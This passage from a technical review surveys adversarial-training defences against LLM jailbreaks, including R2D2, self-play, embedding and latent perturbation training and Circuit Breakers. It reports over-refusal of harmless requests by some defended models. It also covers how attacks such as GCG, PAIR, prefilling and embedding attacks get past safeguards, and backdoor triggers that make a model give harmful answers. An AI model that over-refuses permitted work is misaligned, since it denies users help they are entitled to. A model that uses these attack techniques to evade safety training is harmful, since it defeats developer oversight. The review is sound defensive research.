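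Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with R2D2, following the recipe for the chat model Zephyr 7B. GCG succeeded against the resulting model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. Averaged over all the attacks, the R2D2 model had the third-lowest attack success rate, behind those two Llama models. Every attack succeeded less often against it than against the ordinary Zephyr 7B, so training on one kind of attack helped against others.

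The improvement was smaller on PAIR, TAP and Stochastic Few-Shot, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as dissimilar to GCG. They suggest that training may need several diverse attacks to produce robustness that generalises. Another possible explanation is that R2D2 partly spoils the gradients GCG uses, as one-step training did with image classifiers. GCG could not reach a low loss on the trained model, which is consistent with this. But R2D2 also gave the lowest ASR against a transfer version of GCG, which computes its suffixes on other models, so spoiled gradients cannot explain the whole gain.

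On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct. This is a moderate drop, but MT-Bench was not built to measure over-refusal. The attacks used to train R2D2 all contain harmful requests, so the model learns when to help only from the ordinary conversations in the third loss.

### Short suffixes in training, long suffixes in attacks

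Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but they take more memory and time to optimise. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that training on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt{M}$ is enough to defend against suffixes of length proportional to $M$.

The proof concerns a linear transformer with a single attention layer, which is much simpler than a chatbot. The model performs regression from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains $N$ input vectors of dimension $d$, each with a number computed from it by a hidden linear rule, and the model must predict the number for one more vector. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and can shift each of their input vectors by a limited distance. These shifted examples stand in for the tokens of a jailbreak suffix.

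Let $M_{\text{train}}$ be the number of shifted examples in training and $M_{\text{test}}$ the number in a later attack. Fu and colleagues prove that the trained model's expected squared error under the worst attack, $\mathcal{R}$, satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}\ \le\ O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term depends on the two suffix lengths. Making the attacker's suffix four times as long multiplies $M_{\text{test}}^2$ by 16, and doubling the length of the training suffix multiplies $M_{\text{train}}^4$ by 16, so the bound stays the same. The result assumes that neither suffix is much longer than the original prompt. It also assumes that training minimises an upper limit on the adversarial loss, because the loss itself was too hard to analyse.

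Even within this setting, the theorem is weaker than the headline claim suggests. The full version of the bound is always at least twice the trace of the input vectors' covariance matrix. A model that ignored its prompt and always predicted zero would have a quarter of that error, whatever the suffix. The theorem therefore shows how an upper bound on the error changes with the two lengths, but not that the error is small. The notation also hides constants, so a developer can't use it to determine whether training on ten-token suffixes is enough to defend against hundred-token ones.

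Fu and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting and took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes.

When GCG was also the test attack, the attack success rate (ASR) on all five models correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, where $M$ is the suffix length, with coefficients above 0.7. This supports the practical advice, but it doesn't show that the square root is the right form. If longer test suffixes raise the ASR and longer training suffixes lower it, the ASR will tend to correlate with many ratios of the two lengths, including $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$.

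The correlation was less consistent for other suffix attacks. It was significant on only some of the models for BEAST and GCQ, two search methods not used in training, and Fu and colleagues suggest that training on a single attack may not generalise well to unseen ones. Two further suffix attacks mostly showed no correlation, because training had reduced their attack success rates to nearly zero.

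Both the theorem and the training data cover suffixes only. Fu and colleagues also tested two other kinds of attack on two of the models, with mixed results. DeepInception is a rule-written attack that wraps a request in layers of fiction. Its ASR fell from 76% to 0% on Vicuna-7B after training on 20-token suffixes, and from 89% to 0% on Qwen2.5-7B after training on five-token suffixes. Training on longer suffixes did not reliably help against PAIR, whose ASR on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 42% with 20-token suffixes but only to 55% with 50-token ones.

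The DeepInception result is surprising because a gibberish suffix has little in common with a story. The models may have learned to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar contexts, or they may have become quick to refuse anything unusual. The usefulness test, AlpacaEval, can't distinguish these explanations because it consists of ordinary instructions. Testing the models on harmless requests wrapped in the same layers of fiction would have distinguished them.

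### Transfer and model size

Moving the optimised string to another part of the prompt gives a cleaner test of transfer, because the search method stays the same. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran this test and several others in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Most of their models were classifiers, built from language models to make two-way decisions such as whether an email is spam. Success is easy to define for a classifier, and even tiny models do these tasks well, so the researchers could compare models with 7.6 million to more than 11 billion parameters. But an attack on a classifier only has to flip a label, so the results may not carry over to chatbots.

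In each round of training, Howe and colleagues ran GCG against the current model on some of the training examples and added 200 attacked examples to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5% at every model size.

How far this robustness carried over depended on what changed:

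| Training attack | Test attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | Stronger GCG suffix | Robustness held at all sizes |
| GCG suffix | BEAST suffix | Strong transfer at all sizes |
| GCG suffix | GCG string 90% of the way through the prompt | Most of the robustness carried over on large models, less on small ones |
| GCG suffix | GCG string at the start | No reliable transfer at any size |
| Random tokens | GCG suffix | ASR fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models, with less benefit on large ones |

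The models failed when the attack came at the start of the prompt, even though the attacker used the same optimiser as in training. They had apparently learned to discount text at the end of the prompt, much as the first SecAlign model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw. Howe and colleagues ran the prefix test only once per setting because of the resources it required, but found a similar pattern on other tasks and models.

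Training on random tokens did little to prepare models for an optimised attack, just as training on random noise barely helped image classifiers. Robustness from training on GCG did transfer to BEAST, but BEAST is the weaker attack, so this is less informative about robustness to new threats than transfer from BEAST to GCG would be.

Howe and colleagues found that without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues found no link between size and robustness within families of chat models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because each example took more to process.

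Howe and colleagues also estimated how much computation an attacker needs to keep the ASR at 2% as the developer trains for longer. At every model size, when the developer doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain that rate by less than doubling theirs. The attacker's advantage was even larger with new attacks. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large models might take more computation to attack than to defend. This assumes that the trend continues well beyond the models they tested.

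### Attackers that learn which tactics work

GCG starts from scratch for every request, while a trained attacker can use what it learned from earlier attempts. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* to WildTeaming's collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. The collection allows more than 8 trillion combinations of one request and two tactics.

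Zymet and colleagues replaced WildTeaming's random choice of tactics with a bandit, an algorithm that learns from rewards which options to choose while still trying uncertain ones. In each trial, the bandit uses a small neural network to score 500 random combinations of tactics and picks one. An attacker model writes a prompt from that combination, the target responds, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. The network then updates its predictions. Its inputs are numerical summaries of the texts' meaning, so a success with one tactic also raises its estimates for similar tactics. The resulting prompts are optimised attacks because the bandit selects tactics using feedback from the target, although the tactics themselves come from a fixed list.

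Across 10,000 trials against Llama-3-70B, random combination succeeded 8.8% of the time. A bandit tuned to explore widely reached 15.5%, and one tuned to exploit its successes reached 45.0%. The exploiting bandit's successful attacks were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.352 compared with 0.262 for random combination, so a developer who wants varied training data has to accept a lower success rate.

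The learned preferences partly transferred between targets. A bandit trained against the smaller Mistral-7B and then frozen succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama-3-70B, almost three times the random rate. Different models evidently share some weaknesses, which supports the idea that training attacks resemble future ones. Zymet and colleagues showed that the bandit can supply better attacks, but they did not test whether training a defender on those attacks makes it more robust.

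### Self-play

In self-play, the attacker and the defender learn together. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that uses a single language model for both roles. As the attacker, the model rewrites a plain request. It then answers the rewritten version as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model labels the exchange, and reinforcement learning updates the shared model after both turns.

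Half of the starting requests are harmless. The attacker scores when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request that has been made to look suspicious, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything. The training data also includes harmless requests that look like attacks, which R2D2's training data lacks.

Liu and colleagues offer a theoretical guarantee for an idealised version of the game. They show that no prompt obtains an answer the judge considers harmful at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. In this version, the judge gives the defender a negative reward for a harmful answer and zero for a plain refusal, and the attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium must be at least zero. If some prompt still obtained a harmful answer,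 the attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium.

This guarantee is the same as that of a min-max loss of zero, and it has the same limitation. It holds only if the attacker would find a successful prompt whenever one existed, but a trained attacker explores only a small part of the possible text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The guarantee also depends on the judge, since any harmful answer that the judge fails to recognise counts as safe.

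The experiments compared self-play with training the defender on static attack data. On the adversarial harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, the undefended Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had an ASR of 74.2%. Static training reduced this to 51.4% and self-play to 27.2%, but both made the model much worse at following ordinary instructions. Liu and colleagues repaired this by also training on answers from the original model, after which the ASR was 50.5% with static training and 37.2% with self-play. This reduced self-play's advantage from 24 points to 13. On DAN, a set of existing jailbreak prompts, self-play had no advantage (10.6%, compared with 10.4% for static training).

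Three search-based attacks that were not used in training were a harder test. Of these, AutoDAN optimises readable jailbreaks, and X-Teaming uses GPT-4o to help plan attacks over several turns of conversation. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after self-play.

| Model | PAIR | AutoDAN | X-Teaming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.7% → 14.8% | 51.8% → 45.2% | 88% → 62% |
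| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.5% → 18.5% | 55.5% → 33.6% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.8% → 10.8% | 17.0% → 10.5% | 76% → 66% |

Self-play improved robustness to all three attacks and cut PAIR's success rate by 39% to 51% in relative terms, so its benefits extend to some extent beyond the attacker used in training. But X-Teaming still succeeded at least 62% of the time. The self-play game consists of one prompt and one answer, so the defender gets no practice against attacks spread over several turns.

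Self-play also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender kept adapting, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. Even then, the attacks were only as varied as if they had been spread evenly across about 4.6 of the 35 tactics in the classification.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) proposes training two separate models, an attacker and a defender, at the same time. It drops the assumption that one model's gain is always the other's loss, because their aims are not exactly opposite.

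Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to rewrite harmful requests, without giving it jailbreak templates or examples. The attacker earned a reward only when the target answered and the answer still served the original harmful purpose. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse the successful rewrites and tested it on five kinds of attack that it had not trained on. The average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more specific and convincing harmful answers, fell by 43.2%. They report that an otherwise identical defender trained on a fixed family of attacks did not generalise in this way.

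They conclude that the attacker had discovered basic tactics that many jailbreak methods share. That is plausible, since the attacker had learned framings such as fiction and assumed personas, which other methods also use. But it also means that the held-out attacks may have been less unfamiliar than their names suggest. The score fell less for PAIR, by 20% to 28%. Translation into less common languages became more effective on one of the two benchmarks, where the score rose from 0.040 to 0.115. A set of handwritten role-play prompts still succeeded 27.8% of the time.

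The defender refused none of 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, but its training had included other harmless instructions from the same dataset. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals increased, especially for fiction and role-play. The MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, a much larger drop than R2D2's.

For agents, *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) compares a co-trained attacker with a fixed one. Co-training reduced the ASR from 31.0% to 17.8% on one safety benchmark and from 38.6% to 31.3% on another. The fixed-attacker version also lacked a scheme for weighting the training tasks, so the adapting attacker may not account for all of the reduction. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original model and 49.8% against the final defender, which had trained alongside it.

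Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, identify two ways in which such loops go wrong. The attacker can settle on a few profitable tactics, so the defender practises against only those. The defender can also forget. Let $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ be the attacks that worked at an earlier step $t_0$, and $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ the success rate of attack $x$ against the defender at a later step $t$. Forgetting is then the average increase

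$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\text{ASR}_t(x)-\text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

A positive value means that old attacks have become more effective again. R2D2's pool offers limited protection against this, because each improved attack overwrites the one before it.

DACE counters forgetting by keeping an archive of successful attacks. If an attack has $s$ recorded successes and $f$ failures, its estimated success rate is $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$, so one success in one attempt gives 67% and ten in ten gives 92%. Training replays attacks that are probably still dangerous, and sometimes ones whose danger is uncertain. Results gradually lose weight as they age, because the defender has changed since they were recorded.

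DACE sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack, and gives the attacker extra reward for using neglected cells so that it doesn't settle on a narrow range of attacks. Earlier methods rewarded unusual wording, which an attacker can achieve by rephrasing the same trick. Yu and colleagues report better robustness to attacks from outside training. But people chose the ten styles in advance, so the extra reward spreads attacks across known styles and doesn't specifically reward new ones.

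## Training against perturbed embeddings and activations

Optimised attacks take a lot of computation to find, mainly because they have to be text. A language model first converts each token of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Unlike tokens, which are discrete, embeddings can change by any amount, as pixel values can, so a developer with access to the model can shift them in small steps towards whatever makes a harmful answer most likely. The same method works for activations, the numbers that the model's later layers compute from the embeddings.

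The perturbed embeddings and activations usually match no text that a user could type. This doesn't matter for training if text attacks succeed by causing similar changes inside the model. Many differently worded jailbreaks might then have the same internal effect, and training against that effect would cover all of them, including ones nobody has written yet.

But an embedding perturbation slightly shifts the embeddings of a request's tokens, whereas a jailbreak usually surrounds the request with new text. GCG suffixes and role-play stories therefore lie outside the set $\mathcal{S}$ that this training covers, so only experiments can show whether the robustness extends to them.

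### Perturbing the input embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, developed two forms of in-loop training on embedding perturbations, CAT and CAPO. The training data contain no jailbreak prompts. Each example consists of a plain harmful request $x$, a fixed one-sentence refusal $y_w$ and a harmful answer $y_l$. If $E(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the request and $\delta_i$ is the shift to its $i$th token, the attack looks for

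$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta\big(y_l\mid E(x)+\delta\big)$$

The search takes ten gradient steps. Each shift stays within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which ranged from 5% to 30% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. CAT then updates the model to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}=-\log p_\theta\big(y_w\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)+\log p_\theta\big(y_l\mid E(x)+\delta^*\big)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

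(leaving out the weights on the terms). The first two terms serve the same purposes as R2D2's toward and away losses, and the third keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary conversations $(x_u,y_u)$. R2D2's away loss levels off once the harmful answer is unlikely, but the second term here can fall without limit. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models stopped answering harmless requests when training lowered this term too far, so their method almost switches it off below a threshold.

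CAPO uses a preference loss instead. As in SecAlign, $\Delta(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability relative to a frozen copy of the model, but here only the model in training receives the perturbed embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two changes is 2. The ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's is then about 7.4 times what it was in the original model without an attack. A larger difference raises the loss, which discourages the model from refusing everything, so CAPO doesn't need to train on ordinary conversations.

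One perturbation takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for one R2D2 attack update. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that a whole R2D2 training run takes at least 299 times as many passes as one with CAPO or CAT. They assume 2,000 R2D2 updates with 32 attacks each, based on its published code. Mazeika and colleagues describe a run with 500 updates and eight attacks each, which by the same calculation would take roughly 19 times as many passes as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT.

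The tests used 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, with text attacks that were absent from training. The table shows each attack's ASR and the MT-Bench score before and after training.

| Model and method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.14 → 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 8.14 → 7.53 |
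| Gemma-2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.76 → 4.64 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 5.76 → 4.58 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.74 → 5.81 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.28 → 5.51 |

Robustness to small numerical changes clearly carried over to GCG and AutoDAN. The results for PAIR, whose prompts read most like ordinary writing, were much less consistent. With only 40 requests, even a measured attack success rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%.

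The perturbations themselves seem to produce the gain. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points, or one request in 40. When they used CAPO with a single large gradient step instead of ten, it fell by 62.5 points. Image classifiers trained with one-step perturbations had failed against a stronger search in the same space. Xhonneux and colleagues tested their one-step model only with GCG, so they could have missed the same failure.

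They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attack and its loss under GCG. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all from versions of Gemma.

To measure over-refusal, Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same blunt style as the harmful training requests, such as "Tell me a story". The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them, the CAT version of Phi-3-Mini answered 65%, and the other models in the table answered at least 90%. Both R2D2 and their own models often refused a command but complied when the same request was phrased as a polite question, whether or not the request was harmful. Politely worded harmful requests, with no other attack, succeeded 10% of the time on the CAT version of Phi-3-Mini and 15% on the CAT version of Mistral. The harmful training requests were mostly commands,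 so the models had partly learned to refuse requests because they were phrased as commands. This shortcut is like the one that made SecAlign ignore the last instruction.

Another group found broader robustness from CAT but a greater loss of usefulness. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, trained six models with CAT and ran six text attacks on each. Success rates fell in 35 of the 36 combinations. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 56.0% to 12.2%, a far better result than Xhonneux and colleagues had obtained. But the model's win rate against an older reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, and a model this bad at ordinary requests may fail at harmful ones for the same reason. The two groups also used different Mistral versions, training settings and scoring, so the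 reason for the better PAIR result is uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B kept more of its usefulness. Its win rate fell from 91.1% to 77.1%, while GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%.

### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

Fu and Wang also offer a mathematical explanation of the transfer from embeddings to text. They start with the linear transformer from the theorem on short training suffixes, which performs regression from $N$ examples in its prompt, and add an embedding matrix $W$ that converts each input vector into a $d$-dimensional embedding.

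During training, the attacker shifts the embedding of every example by up to $\varepsilon$. In the later attack, the attacker instead shifts the last $M$ input vectors by up to $\rho$, before the model embeds them. The input vectors stand in for text, so the theorem connects training in one space with attacks in the other. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ be the singular values of $W$ after training, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The expected squared error under the worst attack, $\mathcal{R}$, satisfies

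$$\mathcal{R}\ \le\ O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

A larger training perturbation increases the denominator and so lowers the bound. For example, if the smallest singular value is 1, the first term is 1/2 of its value at $\varepsilon = 0$ when $\varepsilon = 1$, and 1/17 of that value when $\varepsilon = 2$.

This reasoning holds the singular values fixed, but training sets them too. If training scaled up all the embeddings, a perturbation of the same size would matter less, and the first term would grow again. The second term does not shrink with $\varepsilon$, so the theorem does not show that the error becomes small. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model with a fixed $W$, a very large $\varepsilon$ pushes every prediction towards zero, whatever the prompt contains. Such a model is hard to manipulate because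 its predictions barely depend on its input, much as a chatbot that refuses everything is hard to jailbreak.

The proof also needs several assumptions:

- As in the theorem on short suffixes, attention is linear and training minimises an upper limit on the adversarial loss.
- The weights start from a special symmetric arrangement.
- Embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Real language models meet this condition if one treats each token as a vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary.
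- The later attack changes examples at the end of the prompt by a bounded amount, so it resembles a suffix more than a rewritten request.

In training, the attacker tries only to make the regression wrong, whereas CAT's perturbations are chosen to produce a particular harmful answer. The theorem plausibly explains the transfer to suffix attacks, but it can't be used to predict how well a chatbot will withstand PAIR.

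The bound suggests keeping the singular values neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT. Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65.1% with the penalty and 36.7% without it, though attacks succeeded slightly more often with it. Their Llama 3 model's win rate was lower with the penalty, at 29.7% compared with 45.7%. When they added the penalty, they also reduced the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, and this change alone could make a model more useful and less robust. The experiments therefore do little to confirm the theory.

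### Perturbing hidden activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed activations deeper in the model. They suspect that ordinary fine-tuning hides harmful abilities without removing them. Later layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, so perturbing those layers might reach the hidden abilities more directly.

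Write the model as two functions. The function $f_\theta$ turns the prompt into the activations at some layer, and $g_\theta$ turns those activations into an answer. Training then alternates between finding a perturbation and updating the model:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y_l\big),\qquad \min_\theta\,L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y_w\big)$$

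In an earlier, untargeted version by Casper and colleagues, the perturbation only had to make the desired answer $y_w$ less likely, which it could do by making the model produce gibberish. The targeted version has to push the model towards the harmful answer $y_l$, as a real jailbreak does. In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others.

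For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations of four layers at once, and only at the positions of the prompt. They also perturbed the embeddings, following Xhonneux and colleagues, so the results below are for both kinds of perturbation together. Language models wrote all the main training data: harmful requests, harmful answers to them and refusals. This data included no jailbreak prompts. The table compares the combined method with refusal training on harmful requests without perturbations, both on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

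| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Prefilling starts the model's answer with words of agreement, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. Most of the improvement on these attacks, and on GCG, came from refusal training alone. Adding perturbations helped most clearly against PAIR, which refusal training alone had made more effective. Xhonneux and colleagues, however, found that training Gemma without perturbations barely affected GCG's success. The two studies used different models, data and losses, so whether perturbations are necessary seems to depend on the rest of the training.

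The model lost little usefulness. Its accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. It still answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones, so blanket refusal does not explain the robustness. On Llama-2, the combined method used about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic judge may have overstated the attack success rates. They also found through manual testing that harmless-sounding questions about history could still elicit forbidden instructions.

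Sheshadri and colleagues also tested an unusually unfamiliar input, the backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden trigger phrase that someone has trained a model to obey, here by giving harmful answers. They tried to remove five backdoors without knowing the triggers, by training on a general dataset of harmful and harmless answers. They scored the results with a reward model that gives safer answers higher values. On one model, the average score with the trigger present was −12.9 before this training. Preference optimisation alone raised it to −8.7, and adding activation perturbations raised it to 2.7. The perturbations had evidently produced internal states close enough to those caused by the trigger for the training to carry over, even though no training prompt contained it. But the developers knew roughly what bad behaviour to look for, and perturbations aimed at one kind of harm may not expose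 another.

Some later methods choose the perturbation directly instead of searching for it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, average the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. They keep the dimensions in which this difference is most stable, then subtract it from the activations of a harmful request:

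$$\hat{H}=H-\lambda\,M\odot\hat{D}$$

Here $H$ is the original activation, $\hat{D}$ the average difference, $M$ a mask that selects the stable dimensions and $\lambda$ the strength of the attack. The later layers receive activations that resemble those of a harmless request, and training teaches the model to refuse the request anyway. This training may also make the model refuse requests that only sound harmful. To limit this, Yi and colleagues use a classifier to detect such requests when the model is in use and move their activations back towards those of harmless ones.

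### Circuit Breakers: training on harmful answers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train models without using any attacks. A model that writes a harmful answer has to represent harmful content internally, whichever prompt led to it. Their method, Circuit Breakers, changes those representations so that the model cannot continue the answer.

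The training data consist of a harmful set and a retain set of harmless text. Let $h_0$ be the activations of the original model and $h_\theta$ those of the model in training, measured at layers 10 and 20. For harmful text $x_s$ and retained text $x_r$, the two losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_s),h_\theta(x_s))\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\|h_0(x_r)-h_\theta(x_r)\|_2$$

The cosine equals 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At the start the two models are identical, so $\mathcal{L}_s$ is 1. Training turns the harmful activations away from their original direction until the loss reaches zero, while $\mathcal{L}_r$ keeps the model's other activations where they were. At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

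$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

Training starts with the rerouting loss alone and ends with equal weight on both losses. It took 150 steps, or 20 minutes on one GPU. When the trained model begins a harmful answer, its output often turns into meaningless text.

An uncensored language model wrote the harmful set, which contains short harmful requests with answers. Zou and colleagues mention no jailbreak prompts in it. For Llama-3, which would normally refuse such requests, they kept only the answers, so that the text would produce harmful activations instead of a refusal. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, harmless requests that sound harmful and, for Llama-3, extra refusals.

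Nasr and colleagues' description of training attacks made with heuristics and optimisation therefore does not fit Circuit Breakers, nor does it fit StruQ or Meta SecAlign. Zou and colleagues present Circuit Breakers as an alternative to adversarial training. They did use attacks in a smaller role, testing on static attacks from HarmBench to choose the training settings. The attacks in the final tests may therefore have been more familiar than they would seem from the training data alone.

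The table gives their ASRs on HarmBench. The R2D2 model started from a different version of Mistral 7B.

| Attack | Mistral, undefended | R2D2 | Mistral, Circuit Breakers | Llama-3, undefended | Llama-3, Circuit Breakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
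| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it had trained on, while Circuit Breakers did better against every other attack in the table. With Circuit Breakers, MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1. The refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from real users rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3, compared with 10.6% for R2D2.

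These results support training on the harmful answer, which attacks have in common, but the training then has to cover the range of harmful answers. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model's robustness to another category depended largely on how close that category was to its training data. A model trained only on cybercrime generalised less well than one trained on the broader category of illegal activities. Distance from the training data still matters, as in the theorem from image classification, but here it is distance in the subject of the answer rather than in the form of the attack.

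For comparison, Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the same data to recognise harmful activations and stop the model mid-answer. Averaged over five kinds of test, the ASR on Mistral was 14.3% with the classifier and 11.2% with Circuit Breakers. Much of Circuit Breakers' robustness may therefore come from monitoring for harmful content throughout the answer. However, none of the attackers was trying to fool the classifier.

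### Re-testing with stronger embedding attacks

The low success rates for embedding attacks were surprising, because this attacker could set the added embeddings to any values. Work on other kinds of model had led researchers to expect such an attack to succeed every time. A low rate might therefore mean the search had failed.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test with a better search. They used only the sign of the gradient, which made the attack less sensitive to its step size, and started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters. These changes raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama-3. When they also sampled 20 answers to each request during the search and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, it succeeded on 100% of requests against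 both models.

The last increase comes partly from a more generous measure, which gives the attacker 20 chances per request. But the first two changes alone show that the original evaluation greatly overstated robustness to embedding attacks. The same attack succeeded every time on three other models, and Xhonneux and colleagues found that unlimited embedding attacks broke all their own models too, so the result does not show that Circuit Breakers are worse than other defences. Schwinn, who worked on both papers, recommends such attacks mainly as a check on the evaluation.

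Schwinn and Geisler also point out that embedding attacks are unrealistic for proprietary models, because the attacker needs direct access to the input embeddings. They are a real threat to models with public weights. The re-test does not overturn Zou and colleagues' results for text attacks, though Schwinn and Geisler mention early reports of people getting past the defence by hand.

### Simulating jailbroken activations

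*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a defence that also trains without jailbreak prompts. Training starts from the model's activations on harmful requests that it refuses. An inner step searches for directions in which to push those activations to simulate the states that a successful attack might produce. An outer step trains a steering mechanism, which adjusts activations as the model runs, to move the simulated states back towards refusal and leave harmless requests alone. Training repeats both steps, so the simulated attacks keep changing.

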